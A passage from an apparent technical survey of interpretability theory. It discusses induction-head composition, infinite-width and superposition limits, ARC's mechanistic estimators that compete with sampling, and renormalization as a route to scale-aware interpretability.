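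These components also affect what the model does. Deleting the best-scoring component of an inhibition head generally reduced the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7 to 14%, though one of the four heads showed little effect. Merullo and colleagues could switch which name the mover head attended to by setting an inhibition head's output to a multiple of a single singular vector. The signal encodes whether to avoid the first or the second name, whatever the names are.

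However, the method did not find a low-rank channel for key composition, the connection between previous-token heads and induction heads. This is possibly because an induction head has to identify which of about 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary came before, whereas the inhibition signal only has to distinguish two positions. If the token's identity is spread over many partly aligned directions, no single component will stand out.

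A high composition score would not prove that two heads form an induction circuit. Multiplying the previous-token head's W_OV on the right by a rotation leaves every composition score with later heads unchanged, but it could replace the mark for "Zelda" with one close to another token's mark. The induction head would then continue the wrong name. Detecting this requires checking whether tokens match themselves. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) includes a diagonal score, which measures the strength of a matrix's diagonal entries. In a table of match scores with one row and one column per token, these entries are the scores for matches between identical tokens.

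The same paper compares heads by a subspace matching score, the largest cosine between a direction in one head's subspace and a direction in the other's. This score can detect a single shared direction, but it needs a suitable baseline because two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space already have a largest cosine of about 0.55. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) instead uses the projection kernel, which adds up the squared cosines over all the principal directions of two subspaces. The kernel ignores differences in gain, and its baseline for random subspaces of the same dimensions is 5.3 out of a possible 64.

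Other recent work combines the weights with measurements of the running model. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) studies language models that fill in masked tokens and can use context on both sides. The researchers locate induction circuits using attention patterns and the effect of replacing a head's output with its average. To analyze the weights, they convert the models to versions without LayerNorm, an operation that rescales each vector by its own size. They can then split an attention score into a sum of terms, one for each pair of contributions to the query and the key. Unlike composition scores, these methods include the vectors that reach the head.

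### How averages could describe the algorithm

An induction head doesn't depend on any particular neuron. Its match score is the dot product of a query and a key, which becomes an average over h coordinates when divided by h. The Master Theorem predicts such averages in wide networks. Suppose the average is 1 when the query token matches the mark and 0 otherwise. If the averages are multiplied by 10 before the softmax, a single match among 100 tokens receives 99.6% of the attention. A table of averages, with one entry for each pair of tokens, can therefore specify the matching rule completely.

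Dynamical mean-field theory also predicts every layer's kernels and the output throughout training, and Lauditi and colleagues note that it applies to transformers in principle. If a wide transformer learns to complete repeated names, a theory of its training should predict both the completion and the similarities between activations that produce it. In the rainbow experiments, networks kept most of their accuracy after Guth and colleagues resampled every hidden neuron, which is some evidence for this approach.

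Even a correct prediction might not explain the algorithm. The equations produce kernels for every pair of inputs and training times, and someone still has to recognize an induction rule in them. A researcher could use the theory to predict that a model will complete "Zelda Quint" without noticing that the same mechanism completes phone numbers and lines of code.

### Interchangeable neurons and heads

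In the infinite-width limit, all the neurons in a layer are independent draws from the same distribution. Some neurons can still have special roles, because a single distribution can include, for example, a 5% share that respond to one feature and whose outgoing weights differ from those of the rest. The limit only excludes roles that a fixed number of neurons play, however wide the layer is. Simon and colleagues list several studies in which subpopulations of neurons specialize in different features of the data.

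The objection is stronger for attention heads, since a layer has only a few of them. If the number of heads stays fixed while h grows, and attention scores are averages over the h coordinates, all heads start with scores of zero in the limit. Their later attention depends on averages that are the same for every head in the layer, so their attention patterns stay identical. The limit can still describe an induction circuit, because its two heads are in different layers, but it can't describe a layer whose heads have different functions.

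Both cases seem to occur in practice. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, attention averaged over all nine heads of the first layer still concentrated on the previous token, so the layer as a whole took on one role. But in GPT-2 Small, only two of the 12 heads in layer 7 are known inhibition heads. A better limit for such models might increase the number of heads and keep their size fixed. Each head would then start with different random scores, and a fraction of the heads could specialize.

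### Many tokens and features in few dimensions

The infinite-width limit keeps the number of training steps, the batch size and the input dimension fixed as width grows. The number of directions that a layer can learn therefore stays fixed too, while the space available for them keeps growing. An infinitely wide induction head could give every token its own perpendicular direction and match tokens exactly.

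To distinguish V tokens perfectly, the product W_QK W_OV needs rank V, but real heads have much lower rank, such as 64 in GPT-2 Small. If the head assigned each token a random direction in 64 dimensions, two different tokens would typically have a cosine of about ±0.125. In a text with 1,000 different tokens, the best wrong match would score about 0.4 times as high as the right one. The softmax can suppress such errors if the scores are large enough, but the infinite-width theory does not include these errors.

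The assumption of few steps also fails in practice, since language models train on far more tokens than they have neurons per layer. This may not matter if most updates point in similar directions, as the CIFAR-10 results suggest, but training changed the whole spectrum in the language models of Lauditi and colleagues. They also have a one-step theory for networks with many outputs, but leave the correlations between layers to future work. An induction circuit is a correlation of this kind, so the theory doesn't yet cover induction circuits in networks with many outputs, where they matter most.

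Superposition poses a more general problem. Many interpretability researchers think that networks represent more features than they have neurons by using feature directions that are not quite perpendicular. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n in size. If k other features of equal strength are active, they disturb the measurement of one feature by about √(k/n), or 16% for k = 20 and n = 768. Only active features contribute to this error, so a layer can store far more than n features if few are active at once.

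If the number of features grows in proportion to the width, the Master Theorem doesn't apply to all of them together, because it covers a fixed number of vectors. The proportional limit is more suitable, but superposition can still make the features hard to detect in a spectrum. Suppose an n × n weight matrix W connects m input features to m output features, with random feature directions, so that W is a sum of m rank-one terms. If we scale the average eigenvalue of WᵀW to 1, the variance of the eigenvalues is 1 + n/m. With ten times as many connections as neurons, the variance is 1.1, compared with 1 for a purely random matrix. The matrix could therefore store thousands of useful connections and still have a spectrum close to the Marchenko-Pastur law.

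It is unclear how the number of features grows as a network gets wider. Researchers often extract features with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The number of features they find depends on the size of the dictionary. For example, *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes a "scientist" feature that splits into features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer in a larger dictionary. Without an agreed definition of a feature, we can't say whether a wider network has more features or represents the same ones with less interference.

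### Aggregate theory alongside circuit analysis

Simon and colleagues compare their aggregate theory of deep learning to physics and interpretability to biology. They think the theory will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own, because functions with semantic meaning are hard to describe with compact mathematics.

A theory of training could still help researchers by showing when the assumptions of circuit analysis hold. These commonly include that features correspond to directions, that circuits occupy specific parts of a network, that each feature is active on few inputs, and that complex computations consist of simpler ones. Such a theory could also explain why a circuit forms. Simon and colleagues point out that the discovery of induction heads has already led theorists to study how they emerge.

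Their Discretization Hypothesis is a possible reply to the superposition objection. Under this hypothesis, real networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, much as a computer approximates a continuous equation on a grid. Superposition could then be one of the drawbacks of limited width, and an infinite network could give each feature its own direction. The hypothesis would be false if finite size had a general benefit that nothing else could provide. Even if it is true, a theory of the infinite network wouldn't automatically predict the errors a particular small model makes.

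### Mechanistic estimates that compete with sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, wants to predict a particular network's behavior from its weights. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes that an algorithm that uses an explanation of a network's structure should estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. The explanation could be as long as the network's list of parameters and impossible for a person to understand.

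ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. For any architecture, there should be one estimator that works for all parameters when given a suitable explanation. Using as much computation as 1/ε² runs of the network, the estimator should achieve a mean squared error of at most ε² times the variance of the output over random inputs. An explanation could meet this requirement trivially by stating the average output, so the estimator must make estimates for many randomly chosen contexts. It must also be mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its estimates from the network's structure rather than extrapolating from examples. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

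One of ARC's examples shows how large the advantage could be. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so estimating it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ samples. If we know the events are independent, we can estimate each probability separately and multiply the three estimates, which takes about 3 million samples in total.

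*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) does this for wide, fully connected networks with random weights. It takes one network's actual weights and averages over Gaussian inputs, whereas most infinite-width theory keeps the inputs fixed and averages over random weights.

The algorithm follows the distribution of activations through the layers. For inputs with independent standard Gaussian coordinates, the preactivation of neuron i in the first layer is Gaussian with standard deviation s_i, the length of the i-th row of W₁. The ReLU output of that neuron has mean s_i/√(2π). Multiplying these means by the next weight matrix gives the exact average output of a network with one hidden layer, without running the network on any inputs. In deeper networks the preactivations are no longer exactly Gaussian, so the algorithm also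 tracks cumulants. The first- and second-order cumulants are the means and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure departures from a Gaussian.

For polynomial activation functions, fixed depth and small enough ε, Wu and colleagues prove that their algorithm reaches a squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². In tests on ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions of the algorithm outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling at the highest order of cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current code performs less well in running time. The researchers conjecture that the error grows with the ratio of depth to width, as random fluctuations in deep networks do.

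The method is especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. In one test, it estimated probabilities of one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. That many samples would usually include no such event.

Much less is known about trained networks. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher network of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary gradient descent, perhaps because the guarantees apply only to random weights. In 2025, ARC also reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the output weights. Tracking low-order cumulants isn't enough for these networks, because training can make high-order ones important. In ARC's approach, the explanation includes the necessary coefficients,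 but its researchers had not yet found an efficient way to sum the resulting series in general.

For more general trained networks, Wu and colleagues suggest splitting the weights into a structured part and a random part. This resembles the signal-plus-noise model of random matrix theory, but the split must involve several layers at once. In an induction circuit, for example, an estimator that treated W_QK and W_OV as independent random matrices would predict no systematic match between repeated tokens. Wu and colleagues expect that identifying the relevant structure will require the training history, which dynamical mean-field theory also requires.

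### Interpretability across scales

Greenspan and colleagues propose building interpretability tools on renormalization, the method from physics that SETOL also uses. Physicists average over fine details in steps, and after each step they rescale what remains so that the simpler description still gives the right large-scale predictions. Details that matter less with each step are called "irrelevant", and those that matter more are called "relevant".

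They aim to find the scales at which a network organizes features, define which features matter at each scale, and bound the error from ignoring finer details. If guarantees are impossible, they would accept diagnostics that show when a simplified description is safe to use.

Greenspan and colleagues distinguish the coarse-graining that a network performs itself from the coarse-graining that researchers apply to it. For example, a diffusion image generator coarse-grains when it starts from noise and adds the overall composition before the textures. Researchers coarse-grain a network when they keep only the top components of a spectrum or choose the size of a sparse autoencoder. Greenspan and colleagues think the researchers' cutoff should be set by the finest scale at which the network has learned structure. The experiments on deleting small singular values show what can go wrong when it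 isn't.

The proposal is a research agenda, so it doesn't yet provide a proven error bound or a procedure for a trained transformer. According to the proposal, the natural scales remain to be discovered, and a language model may have several. These could include the length of text over which a feature stays stable and the size of a kernel's eigenvalues, which need not match.

Induction heads would be a hard test for renormalization, which works best in physics when interactions are mostly local. An induction head can connect tokens hundreds of positions apart. It also depends on exactly which token occurred, and averaging over nearby text would remove that detail. A useful coarse-graining would have to merge the many directions that carry token identities into one matching rule without losing the identities.
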